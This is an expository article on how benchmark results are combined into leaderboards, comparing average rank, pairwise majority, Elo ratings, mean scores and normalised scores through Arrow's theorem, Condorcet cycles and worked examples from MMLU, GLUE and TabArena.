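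In Arrow's version of IIA, the candidates stay fixed and voters can change where they rank C. Zhang and Hardt restate it for benchmarks as a condition on two different lists of models, so that it covers adding and removing models. The two versions are equivalent for average rank. A method that comes last on every dataset does not change the other methods' ranks, so adding C to the pool has the same effect as moving C up from last place.

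The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings can meet five modest conditions at once, if there are at least three candidates and two voters. The table gives them in benchmark terms, for average rank and for *pairwise majority*, the rule that puts A ahead of B if A does better on more datasets:

| Condition | Meaning | Average rank | Pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|---|
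| Universality | The rule accepts any combination of rankings | yes | yes |
| Ordering | The result is one consistent ranking | yes | no |
| Pareto efficiency | A method that wins on every dataset ranks ahead | yes | yes |
| Non-dictatorship | No single dataset always decides the result | yes | yes |
| IIA | Only the rankings of A and B affect their order | no | yes |

One example is enough to show that average rank fails IIA, without the theorem. The theorem shows that a different formula for combining ranks wouldn't solve the problem, because any replacement that passes IIA must fail one of the other four conditions, for instance by copying the ranking of a single dataset and ignoring the rest.

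Two limits on the theorem matter for benchmarks. First, it applies only to rules that use rankings alone, which excludes mean scores. Mean scores always give a consistent ranking, and the order of two methods depends only on their own scores, but they use the size of the gaps and so need a common scale. Second, the theorem shows only that some combination of rankings causes a failure, not how common such combinations are.

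Rofin and colleagues suggest that IIA may be an unrealistic demand because it ignores near-perfect substitutes among the candidates. This is a weak defence for a leaderboard, because adding a near-perfect substitute, such as a slightly weaker version of an entry, is the easiest way to change the order of an average-rank table.

### Pairwise majority and its cycles

Pairwise majority is the obvious way to keep IIA. In the ten-dataset example, A beats B by six datasets to four, and no number of weakened copies of B changes that. The price is that the majority verdicts may not fit together. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues give an example from the formal logic questions of HELM MMLU, with three metrics as the voters:

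| Rank | Accuracy | Running time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (1.00) |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (1.17) |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Average rank avoids the cycle by giving all three models an average rank of 2.

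The group found cycles in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but they searched broadly. For each subject they tried every set of three metrics out of six (accuracy, running time, output length in bytes and in tokens, and two measures of the probability that the model gives to the text), and they counted the subject as cyclic if any set produced a cycle among any three models. There are 20 such sets and, with 22 models, 1,540 trios, so each subject had about 30,800 chances to be counted as cyclic. The search shows that cycles exist in most subjects in this benchmark, but not that a typical comparison contains one.

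Their other test gives a better idea of how often pairwise majority produces a consistent ranking. It used 83 groups of three to nine models and all 42 sets of at least three metrics from a list of six (four variants of accuracy, plus running time and length). Over all subjects, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, against 67% for random rankings. With one accuracy metric, time and length as the voters, it did so in 81%. Consistent rankings were less common for larger groups, and for the group of nine models the share with three metrics was 80%.

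Metrics that conflict, such as accuracy and speed, should produce more cycles than datasets that all measure accuracy. The evidence with datasets as voters is limited but consistent with this. Gordienko and colleagues found a *Condorcet winner*, a method that beats every other method by majority, on both MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks). Cycles may still exist among the other models. Rofin and colleagues found a Condorcet winner among 30 entries on GLUE, but none among the 22 on SuperGLUE, its harder successor.

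A Condorcet winner is more secure than a winner by average rank, because a new method can displace it only by winning more datasets than it loses in a direct comparison. A winner by average rank may lose to the runner-up when only the two are compared. In the ten-dataset example, B is such a winner once its copy is added.

#### Rules that repair the cycles

Some voting rules always produce a ranking from the majority verdicts. The Copeland rule scores each method by the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it. The Minimax rule ranks methods by the size of their worst defeat, smallest first. Arrow's theorem applies to both, so both sometimes violate IIA.

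Rofin and colleagues measured how often. They started from two random entries on a leaderboard, added the others one at a time in random order, and counted how often a newcomer changed the existing order. The table gives averages over 50 runs, and the last two columns count ties in the full ranking:

| Rule | Changes on GLUE (28 additions) | Changes on SuperGLUE (20 additions) | Ties on GLUE | Ties on SuperGLUE |
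|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 8.0 | 5.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 | 6 | 2 |
| Minimax | 2.9 | 1.1 | 21 | 17 |
| Mean score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Roughly one addition in four changed the order under the Borda count. This experiment did not pick the newcomers for their effect, as the earlier searches for disruptive pools did, so it is better evidence of what an ordinary new entry does, though it covers only two leaderboards and mostly small pools. Copeland reduced the number of changes by about two thirds on GLUE and by more on SuperGLUE. It is less sensitive because a newcomer changes the gap between A's and B's scores only if its majority results against them differ, for instance if it beats A overall but loses to B. Under the Borda count, ranking between them on a single dataset is enough. Minimax did about as well as Copeland but left most systems tied, which makes it a poor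 rule for a full ranking.

The choice of rule also changes which systems rank highly. On GLUE, the human baseline is 15th by mean score but second under rules that reward first places, because people had the best result on several tasks. Rofin and colleagues recommend the Borda count to users who care about every position in the ranking, and rules such as Copeland to users who want the system that beats all others in pairwise comparisons.

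### Single-peaked rankings

Arrow's theorem assumes the rule must work for every combination of rankings, but real rankings may never take the forms that cause cycles. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black found a condition that prevents cycles, which is that the rankings are *single-peaked*. This means the candidates can be placed on a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes candidates less the further they are from it in either direction. In politics the line might run from left to right.

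Gordienko and colleagues give an example from the MMLU questions on human aging. An earlier GPT-4 (June 2023), a later GPT-4 (November 2023) and GPT-3.5 rank as follows:

| Metric | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | later GPT-4, earlier GPT-4, GPT-3.5 |
| Running time | GPT-3.5, earlier GPT-4, later GPT-4 |
| Output length | earlier GPT-4, GPT-3.5, later GPT-4 |

Each metric ranks a different model first, but the rankings are single-peaked on a line with the earlier GPT-4 in the middle, because that model never comes last. Rankings of three candidates are single-peaked exactly when some candidate never comes last, and that candidate goes in the middle. In the cycle on formal logic, each model comes last once, so those rankings are not single-peaked.

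Black proved that if the rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking. Let M be the middle voter's favourite when the voters are ordered by the position of their favourites. Against any candidate to the right of M, every voter whose favourite is M or lies to its left prefers M, and these voters are a majority. The same holds on the left, so M beats every other candidate. The rankings remain single-peaked when M is removed, so the same argument gives a second place, then a third, and so on. IIA also holds, since each pairwise result depends only on how voters rank those two candidates. Pairwise majority therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions except universality.

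In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics that the group tested (41%), the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. This is less reassuring than it looks:

- Where all the metrics were variants of accuracy, 411 of 415 combinations passed. Such metrics nearly always agree, so they hardly need a voting rule.
- Where the metrics included running time or length, 1,015 of 3,071 passed, or 33%.
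- Many of the groups were tiny. With three metrics, a single subject was single-peaked 93% of the time for groups of three models, against 78% for random rankings, but only 23% of the time for the group of nine.
- Breaking ties in the reverse order changed the total only to 1,342, but just 1,208 combinations passed under both orders.

Applying this to a comparison over datasets would require ordering the methods along a line so that every dataset's ranking has a single peak. Model flexibility is a plausible candidate for the ordering, since small datasets might favour simple models and large ones flexible models, with a model of medium flexibility never the worst. But a single dataset on which the medium model comes last, perhaps by chance, breaks the condition. If three methods were equally good and ranked at random on 14 datasets, the probability that at least one of them never came last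 would be about 1%. With dozens of datasets and methods, strict single-peakedness is extremely unlikely.

In Demšar's comparison of C4.5 versions, the *m*-tuned version comes last among the three tuned versions on Adult, the *cf*-tuned version comes last on Iris, and the version with both settings tuned comes last on the breast cancer data. The rankings are therefore not single-peaked, yet the majority verdicts contain no cycle and give the same order as the average ranks. Single-peakedness is sufficient to rule out a cycle but not necessary, so it is better to check the majority verdicts directly.

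When their conditions fail, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the ranking given by the majority verdicts if it is consistent. If it isn't, they recommend reporting the Condorcet winner or, if there is none, the smallest group of methods whose members all beat every method outside it. They tried this on 80 OpenML datasets with seven classifiers, using accuracy, training time and prediction time as the voters on each dataset. None of the datasets was single-peaked, but 40 had a consistent ranking, 21 more had a Condorcet winner, and 18 of the other 19 gave a shortlist of fewer than seven classifiers. To combine datasets, they chose the most central of the individual datasets' rankings, much as a median is the most central of a set of numbers, instead of using majority voting. These counts are therefore weak evidence of how often majorities of datasets would form cycles.

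### Training on the benchmark's tasks

The best recent argument for rank-based rules is that they are hard to cheat in another way, by training a model on the benchmark's own test data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues compared four rules by the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a model to the top. The table gives the median over all models, including the two figures for BIG-Bench Hard mentioned earlier:

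| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | Can other entries reverse two models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 13 | 16 | no |
| Median score | 12 | 23 | no |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 | no, but cycles can occur |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 | yes |

For the mean score, the group could simply sort the tasks by how much the model could gain on each and take the largest gains until they covered the leader's advantage. For the mean win rate, the chosen tasks must close the gap to every competitor at once, so the group solved an optimisation problem for each model. Pairwise majority never requires more than half of the tasks, rounded up, because a model that comes first on half of them at least ties with every competitor. The median model needed exactly this maximum on both benchmarks.

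An invented example shows why a developer must train on many more tasks to match the leader's mean win rate than to match its mean accuracy. Suppose a middling model beats half of its competitors on every task and the leader beats 95% of them. Training on a task raises the model's win rate there from 0.5 to 1, so the developer must train on 90% of the tasks, or 22 of 24, to reach an average of 0.95. Now suppose the same two models have accuracies of 0.45 and 0.70. Training on a task raises the model's accuracy there from 0.45 to 1, far above the leader's 0.70, so 11 tasks are enough. The leader of a large pool normally has a near-perfect win rate, even on a hard benchmark where its accuracy is much lower. How well the mean win rate resists this kind of training therefore depends partly on how many weak models are in the pool.

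The calculation assumes that training on a task gives a perfect score on it and changes no other score, and that competitors do not react. The group describes this as deliberately generous to the developer. But assuming a perfect score is more generous under the mean than under ranks, where narrowly beating the best competitor counts just as much. If training only raised accuracy to 0.80 in the example above, the developer would need 18 tasks under the mean instead of 11, but still 22 under the win rate, provided 0.80 remained the best score. So the real difference between the two rules is probably smaller than the medians suggest.

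Strong models, which are the most likely to reach the top by cheating, need to cheat on fewer tasks under either rule. Among the quarter of models with the highest mean scores on BIG-Bench Hard, the median was 18 tasks under the mean win rate and 9 under the mean. When the group kept only the best model from each uploader, which left 718, these figures fell to 13 and 7. The mean win rate was still the hardest rule to cheat in each of these analyses.

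The group also proved that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under the Borda count, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because the group computed exact solutions for all the models on both benchmarks, and ran the statistical tests, in under two hours on a laptop.

The mean win rate limits how much each changed score can affect the result, but this limit doesn't apply to adding weakened copies of a model to the pool, which changes no existing score. Pool size also affects how many copies are needed to overturn a lead. Among 4,507 models, a lead of one percentage point in mean win rate is about 45 places of average rank. Each copy of the trailing model narrows that gap by at most one place, so at least 46 copies are needed to overturn it. Among 22 models, the same lead is 0.21 places, and one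 copy is enough if the trailing model beats the leader on more than 21% of the tasks.

Submitting copies and training on the tasks also have different remedies. A leaderboard can limit each developer to one entry, which stops deliberate copies but not related models from different developers, and doesn't prevent training on the tasks. Keeping the test data secret makes that training harder but doesn't reduce the effect of copies.

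## What ranks leave out

Permanently fixing a leaderboard's list of entries would prevent new methods from reversing the order of two existing ones. But each dataset would still contribute only a ranking of the methods, and several critics of average ranks object to the information this discards.

### The size of a win

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues describe a choice between two methods. The first has a 90% chance of losing to the second by a trivial amount and a 10% chance of a major gain over it. They expect many people to prefer the first method, but average rank strongly favours the second. When only these two are ranked, the first has an average rank of 1.9 and the second 1.1, and these averages would be the same if the first method's gains were as trivial as its losses.

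One of the invented comparisons in *MARS* is more extreme. Three methods are almost level on 30 datasets, and two of them collapse on another ten:

| Method | Accuracy on 30 easy datasets | Accuracy on 10 hard datasets | Mean accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.950 | 0.940 | 0.9475 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.951 | 0.400 | 0.8133 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.952 | 0.350 | 0.8015 | 1.5 |

If the three methods keep the same order on every dataset within each group, average rank puts them in the opposite order from mean accuracy. A has the worst average rank, although it never trails by more than 0.002 and beats both of the other methods by more than 0.5 on a quarter of the datasets.

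Demšar wanted this property because it stops one extraordinary result from deciding a comparison. It seems right to limit how much one collapse in 40 counts, since it may come from a bug or a badly prepared file. But ten collapses in 40 are a fact about the method, and average rank caps each of them in the same way. The lack of a common scale across datasets does little to justify this either. People may disagree about whether a gain of 0.02 means the same on two datasets, but hardly about whether 0.54 is more than 0.002.

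In a larger pool, ranks partly reflect the size of a win, because other methods can score between the two rivals. If nine methods did so on every dataset where the gain is large and on none where the loss is trivial, the method with the rare large gains would move ahead. Ranks reflect size only through these other methods, so a plain count of wins between two methods, which no other method can affect, contains no information about size. This makes it hard, using only ranks, to account for the size of wins without also letting the choice of competing methods affect the result.

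*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compared 51 models on 101 regression datasets, mainly on how well they predict a whole range of possible outcomes. It ordered the models by average rank and by mean z-score, which reflects the size of the differences that ranks discard. A z-score measures how many standard deviations a model is above or below the average model on a dataset. The two orders had a correlation of about 0.97, averaged over the metrics, so the main text reports only the rank-based tables. This is decent evidence that ranks get the broad order right, but weaker evidence about close rivals, because a correlation of 0.97 between two orders of 51 models still allows a typical model to move three or four places.

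Landsgesell and colleagues also found large gaps in average rank alongside tiny effect sizes. On their main metric, the best model had an average rank of 8.72 and one version of TabPFN had 18.21, yet the standardised difference between them was in the range usually called negligible. This is weak evidence that ranks exaggerate the difference, because the effect size divides the difference between two models' scores by the spread of scores over datasets. Regression datasets have different units, so that spread is probably very large, and almost any two good models would look alike by this measure.

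*OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for models of wearable-device data, sensibly uses both a skill score and average rank. The skill score measures the size of a model's improvements, and average rank is a check that a high skill score doesn't come from "massive gains on a small subset of tasks".

### Equal steps

Average rank also treats every step between positions as equal. Painsky objects that the gap between first and fifth then counts the same as the gap between 21st and 25th. The gap at the top often reflects real superiority, while the lower one is typically negligible, especially when many algorithms are compared.

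The size of the pool matters a great deal here. Suppose the scores on a dataset follow a bell curve. The expected differences in score, in standard deviations, are roughly as follows:

| Methods in the pool | First to fifth | 21st to 25th |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Suppose that method A comes 21st and method B 25th on one dataset, and that B comes first and A fifth on another. Both have an average rank of 13. In a pool of 25 methods, positions 21 to 25 are at the bottom of the table, where scores are as spread out as at the top, so the two methods' advantages are similar in size. In a pool of 50, those positions are in the middle, where scores are close together, and B's advantage is more than four times as large as A's. This crowding also makes the middle positions noisy, since a small chance difference in training can move a method several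 places.

The Borda count, which Painsky mentions as a way to mitigate this, doesn't help because it orders methods just as average rank does. To change the spacing, a rule has to award points in unequal steps. The harmonic mean rank, one of the summaries on the TabArena leaderboard, averages the reciprocals of a method's ranks and then inverts the result. First place contributes 1 to that average, fifth place 0.2, 21st place 0.048 and 25th place 0.040, so the step from first to fifth is about a hundred times as large as the step from 21st to 25th. This goes too far for many purposes, because moving from second place to first counts for more than moving from last to second, and the gap between first and second on a dataset is often due to luck.

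Each step down the ranking on a dataset means that one more competitor did better, so nobody has to decide how much a first place is worth. The objection to equal steps matters only when readers treat ranks as units of quality, which is easy to do when a table gives average ranks to two decimals.

### Consistency and excellence

In *Lost in Aggregation*, Andrej Tschalzev and colleagues examined which kinds of model the TabArena summaries favour. They took the results of 27 models on 51 datasets and added hypothetical models with chosen patterns of ranks. One came sixth on every dataset and topped the leaderboard by both average rank and Elo rating. Another came first on some datasets and last on the rest. Even when it came first on more than half of the datasets, it missed the top ten on four of the five main summaries, all except the harmonic mean rank.

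Coming first by both Elo and average rank is a single result. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, argues that Elo-type ratings put models in the same order as average ranks.

The arithmetic behind both experiments is simple. With the hypothetical model there are 28 entries, so last place is 28th:

| Pattern over 51 datasets | Average rank | Harmonic mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth on all 51 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
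| First on 26, last on 25 | 14.2 | 1.9 |
| First on 42, last on 9 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| First on 26, eleventh on 25 | 5.9 | 1.8 |

Among 28 models, one that comes first on about half the datasets and last on the rest has an average rank of about 14.5, the midpoint. To get a better average rank than a model that always comes sixth, it would have to come first on 42 of the 51 datasets. If ten weaker models were added and it still came last whenever it wasn't first, it would have to come first on 45.

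The last row of the table qualifies the conclusion that average rank rewards consistency, because a model that alternates between first and eleventh does slightly better than one that is always sixth. Average rank penalises large drops, and a model near the top can drop much further than it can rise. Tschalzev's group reached a similar view after finding that, of its own measures, the one that counts failures correlated most closely with the standard summaries.

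Whether this is a fault depends on how people use the benchmark. Someone who must pick one model in advance for every new dataset should care about how far it can fall behind. Someone who can try several models on each new dataset and keep the best loses only computing time when a model fails, and benefits from any model that is sometimes far ahead. Tschalzev and colleagues regard the standard summaries as well suited to the first use, choosing a robust default model, and offer their own measures as a complement.

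#### Counting the datasets where a model is needed

Their measures start from one dataset at a time. TabArena evaluates each model on repeated splits of the data, called folds. The group finds the model with the lowest average error on the dataset, then uses a Wilcoxon test over the folds, at the 5% level, to check which other models are significantly worse. The models that are not significantly worse form the peak set, together with the best one. Three counts follow:

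- *Irreplaceability* is the number of datasets on which a model is the only member of the peak set.
- *Sufficiency* is the number of datasets on which it belongs to the peak set, alone or with others.
- *Fallibility* is the number of datasets on which the median model is significantly better than it.

On any dataset where a model is neither in the peak set nor significantly worse than the median model, the group calls it redundant.

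Nine of the 27 models were irreplaceable on at least one dataset. TabICLv2 was irreplaceable on nine datasets. It looks similar to TabPFN-2.5 on the standard summaries, but each is irreplaceable on datasets where the other is not, so dropping either one would reduce performance on some datasets. CatBoost, TabDPT and ModernNCA are each the single best model on at least one dataset, despite failing on many others.

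RealMLP ranked first when TabArena appeared in 2025. In the new analysis it is never irreplaceable, reaches the peak set on only two datasets and comes 13th by sufficiency, but it has the second-best fallibility, so its strength was avoiding bad results. However, the comparison mixes two pools of models, because the peak sets include strong models that came out after the 2025 ranking. RealMLP may have belonged to more peak sets at the time.

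The Raman benchmark of Koddenbrock and colleagues seems to offer a second example. Partial least squares, long the standard method in that field, is 17th of 28 by Elo rating but comes first on six of the 169 prediction targets, tied for the most among models that aren't foundation models. However, 28 equally good models would average about six first places each, so this is weak evidence of a special strength.

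The group acknowledges that the tests behind the new measures can miss real differences when there are few folds. The peak sets will then be too large. The measures also depend on which models are in the pool. Adding a weakened copy of a model improves the original's average rank, but adding a near-copy good enough to join the peak set means the original no longer counts as irreplaceable. One such copy of TabICLv2 could reduce its irreplaceability count from nine to zero. The group suggests leaving out derivative models, treating each family as one model, or crediting whichever model reached the peak first.

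### Whether average ranks converge

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues also argue that the ranks of all algorithms converge as the number of datasets grows, because of the "no free lunch" theorem. If so, all methods would have about the same average rank on a large enough benchmark. The theorem they cite is about optimisation, the search for the best input to a function, but David Wolpert proved a counterpart for learning from labelled examples, which covers classifiers.

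Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use bowls of oatmeal to illustrate that all classifiers have the same average error on unseen cases when all possible labelings count equally. A classifier must predict whether a bowl is tasty from three features with two values each, so there are eight possible bowls. The training data cover six. The other two can be tasty or not in four combinations. Whatever the classifier predicts for these two bowls, it is right about both in one combination, about one in two combinations, and about neither in one, so its average error is one half.

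This average counts all four combinations equally. The theorem applies the same weighting on a larger scale by assuming a uniform distribution over learning problems, in which every way of labelling the unseen cases is equally likely.

With two classes, exactly one of any two classifiers is right on each unseen case where they disagree. If either is equally likely to be right, each beats the other equally often in the long run. Since this holds for every pair, all methods have the same long-run average rank.

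But the premise also makes learning impossible. In an example from *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), a uniform distribution makes a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Training data then carry no information about new cases, and no classifier can be better than random guessing on average (*Statistical Learning Theory*, 2008).

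That consequence can be checked against real benchmarks. The five time-series classifiers in the matrix published by Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues have mean accuracies between 82% and 86% on 108 datasets. Guessing would give 50% on datasets with two classes and less on those with more. No method could reach scores like these if the datasets in such collections were typical of those the theorem assumes.

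Benchmark builders also choose datasets that models can learn from. Koddenbrock and colleagues checked whether any model could learn something about each prediction target, and scored the target as a draw between all models if none could. Under the theorem's premise, almost every target would be such a draw.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, rejects the reading on which the convergence claim depends. He writes that the theorems are in no sense an argument for a uniform distribution, which he treats as a tool for proving other results. How well an algorithm does depends on how well it fits the problems that people actually give it. He adds that knowing real problems are not uniform doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden is on him to justify the uniform distribution. There is a real dispute about what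 can be justified before seeing any results, but it matters less for benchmarks, which measure how methods do on actual datasets.

The theorem also holds for some non-uniform distributions, which could be offered in defence of the convergence claim. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite work showing that these distributions must still keep a certain symmetry, and accuracies far above chance are evidence against any distribution of this kind.

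Average ranks become easier to tell apart with more datasets of the same sort, because the chance variation of each average around its long-run value shrinks with the square root of the number of datasets. If the 51 models in *ScoringBench* were equally good, each would have an expected average rank of 26, with a standard error of about 1.5 over 101 datasets. The leading model's average rank of 8.72 is nearly twelve standard errors below that.

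Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker version of the no-free-lunch theorem that does not assume a uniform distribution over problems. Every algorithm that works from data alone does badly on some problem where another algorithm does well. The long-run value of an average rank therefore depends on the kind of datasets collected, and a method that leads on small medical tables may settle at a very different rank on sensor recordings.

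## Other summaries and what each depends on

A rank measures a method against its competitors, so average ranks depend on which methods are compared. Several other summaries have the same dependence, though it is less obvious. Some fit ratings to wins and losses, and others rescale errors against the best method in the table. A summary avoids this dependence only if it orders any two methods using their own scores alone. Summaries that do so either need scores that are comparable across datasets or leave some pairs of methods unordered.

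### Mean scores and the Multiple Comparison Matrix

The difference between two mean scores is the mean of the differences on the individual datasets:

$$\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_{iA} - s_{iB})$$

This formula uses only the scores of A and B, so changing the other methods in the pool cannot reverse their order. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues therefore order methods by mean score in their Multiple Comparison Matrix, a grid with a row and a column for each method. The cell where A's row meets B's column gives the mean difference in score, the numbers of datasets on which A wins, ties and loses, and the uncorrected p-value of a Wilcoxon test. Colour shows the size of the mean difference, and bold type marks p-values below 0.05. Someone proposing a new method can print only the rows for that method. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues recommend reading the p-value as a description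 of how far apart two methods are on this benchmark, not as a forecast for new datasets.

Their matrix for five time-series classifiers on 108 datasets contains a rank reversal that they do not mention. ROCKET beats H-InceptionTime on 51 datasets, loses on 49 and ties on eight, and its mean accuracy is higher by 0.0008. But the average ranks, computed from the win counts in the matrix, are 2.88 for ROCKET and 2.86 for H-InceptionTime, which puts H-InceptionTime ahead. If ResNet, the weakest of the five, is removed, the two tie at 2.55. If only the two remain, ROCKET leads. The Wilcoxon p-value of 0.75 suggests that neither order means much, but a table of average ranks for all five would still place H-InceptionTime above ROCKET.

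Using the mean assumes that a gain of 0.01 is worth the same on every dataset. This is easier to accept for accuracies on one archive of time-series problems than for squared errors with different units. In 2006, Demšar quoted Geoffrey Webb's doubts about comparing error rates across domains. Webb is one of the matrix's inventors, so the group presumably knew the objection and judged it the lesser problem. The win counts help because they let a reader see when a few datasets produce the whole mean difference.

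Taking logarithms relaxes the assumption. Webb's earlier proposal, the geometric mean of the ratio between two methods' errors, amounts to averaging this difference:

$$\ln e_{iA} - \ln e_{iB} = \ln\frac{e_{iA}}{e_{iB}}$$

The geometric mean of error ratios doesn't need a common unit, because changing the unit on a dataset multiplies both errors by the same factor, which cancels. It doesn't need a fixed pool of methods either, because the order of two methods depends only on their own errors. It does assume that halving an error counts the same everywhere, whether from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.02 to 0.01. Very small errors therefore carry great weight. For example, going from 0.01 to 0.0001 counts as much as nearly seven halvings. An error of zero, which all four versions of C4.5 have on Demšar's Mushroom data, has no logarithm.

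Both means are free of the pool only if a new entry does not also change which datasets the comparison uses.

### Elo ratings

An Elo rating, a system that comes from chess, treats each dataset as a round of matches in which every two methods meet once and the one with the lower error wins. Underneath is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each method *i* a positive strength $\alpha_i$ and sets the probability that it beats method *j* to

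$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \alpha_j} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_j - E_i)/400}}$$

where the rating $E_i$ is $400 \log_{10} \alpha_i$ plus a constant. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of winning. *TabArena* sets the constant so that a random forest with default settings has 1,000 points.

The usual fit chooses the strengths that make the observed wins most probable. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of datasets on which *i* beats *j*, with a tie counting as half, and let $n_{ij}$ be the number on which they meet. The log-likelihood is the sum of $w_{ij} \ln \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \alpha_j}$ over all ordered pairs. Setting its derivative with respect to $\ln \alpha_i$ to zero gives one equation for each method:

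$$W_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\, \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \alpha_j}$$

At the best fit, then, the model predicts exactly as many wins for each method as it had. In a complete score table every pair meets on all *N* datasets, so each $n_{ij}$ equals *N*. Subtracting B's equation from A's gives

$$\frac{W_A - W_B}{N} = \left[\frac{\alpha_A - \alpha_B}{\alpha_A + \alpha_B}\right] + \sum_{C \neq A,B} \left[\frac{\alpha_A}{\alpha_A + \alpha_C} - \frac{\alpha_B}{\alpha_B + \alpha_C}\right]$$

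Every bracket is positive if A is stronger than B, because a stronger method has a better chance against any opponent C, and negative if B is stronger. Ratings therefore put the methods in the same order as total wins. Total wins are the same as Borda scores, so Elo ratings and average ranks also give the same order.

(The fit has finite ratings unless the pool splits into two groups, one of which never loses to the other. A method that wins every match would have an infinite rating.)

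The *TabArena* leaderboard agrees with this result. Its 38 entries with the highest Elo ratings, from 1,569 down to 970, are in the same order by average rank, which rises from 8.5 to 34.0. *Lost in Aggregation* reports "nearly identical" orders for Elo, average rank and win rate on the larger 2026 leaderboard. The small remaining differences probably come from how the software fits the ratings, for example by averaging over resampled datasets, since an exact fit to a complete table would leave none.

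Elo ratings therefore reverse whenever average ranks do. In the ten-dataset example, A beats B six times out of ten, which gives A a lead of 70 points when only the two compete. After the weakened copy of B joins, B leads A by 53 points. The fitted model then gives A a 42% chance of beating B, although A beat B on 60% of the datasets. An Elo gap is therefore not a reliable guide to how two particular methods compare. *TabPFN-3* reports that one version of the model leads all models outside its own family by more than 200 Elo points on TabArena, and it also gives the pairwise win rates of the strongest models. Each of those rates depends only on the two methods compared.

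The confidence intervals around the ratings do not account for this dependence either, because *TabArena* computes them by resampling its results 100 times with the same pool of methods.

Elo is useful when some pairs are compared more often than others, as on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two language models. Total wins would then favour a model that faced many weak opponents, and the Elo fit corrects for opponents' strength. A complete benchmark table has no such imbalance, so there the rating adds only an estimate of how far apart the methods are, which assumes that one number per method explains all its results. Painsky objects that even independent, normally distributed scores with different means do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

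### Rescaling by the best or the median method

Some summaries on the TabArena leaderboard try to keep the size of the gaps while removing the units. The normalised score does this by giving the best method on each dataset a score of 1 and the median method a score of 0:

$$\text{normalised score}_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\text{median}_i - e_{ij}}{\text{median}_i - \text{best}_i}\right)$$

The maximum clips the scores of all methods below the median to 0, so a slightly poor result and a total failure count the same. The leaderboard averages these scores over the datasets. Both reference points come from the pool, and the median moves even when a newcomer loses to everyone. An example with two datasets makes this plain. The entries are errors, so lower is better:

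| Method | Error on dataset 1 | Error on dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Weak baseline 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Weak baseline 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Specialist D | 0.02 | 0.40 |

With only A, B and C in the pool, B has the median error on both datasets and scores 0. A and C each win one dataset and do worse than the median on the other, so both average 0.5. Adding the two weak baselines moves the median error to 0.30 on both datasets. B now scores (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.10) = 0.5 on the first and (0.30 − 0.22)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.8 on the second, an average of 0.65, which moves it from last place to first. The average ranks of A, B and C are all equal and do not change when the baselines are added.

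The jump comes from the denominator. Before the baselines were added, an advantage of 0.02 on dataset 2 was worth a full point because B was only 0.02 behind the best method. Afterwards, a full point required an advantage of 0.10. When half the pool is nearly level with the winner on a dataset, normalising therefore turns tiny differences into large ones, and adding weak methods reduces this effect. Fixed reference points, such as the error of random guessing and an error of zero, would make the normalised score independent of the pool.

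*Improvability* asks how much lower the best method's error is than a given method's, as a percentage of the latter:

$$\text{improvability}_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij} - \text{best}_i}{e_{ij}} \times 100\%$$

Lower is better. Weak baselines cannot affect it, because they never set the best error. Strong newcomers can. On one dataset, the difference between A's and B's improvability is

$$\text{best}_i \left(\frac{1}{e_{iB}} - \frac{1}{e_{iA}}\right) \times 100\%$$

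so the best error acts as a weight on the comparison of the two. When a new method greatly lowers the best error on a dataset, that dataset almost stops counting in the comparison of older methods, all of which now look almost equally far behind.

Written as a formula, the harmonic mean rank is

$$\text{harmonic mean rank}_j = \frac{N}{\sum_{i} 1/r_{ij}}$$

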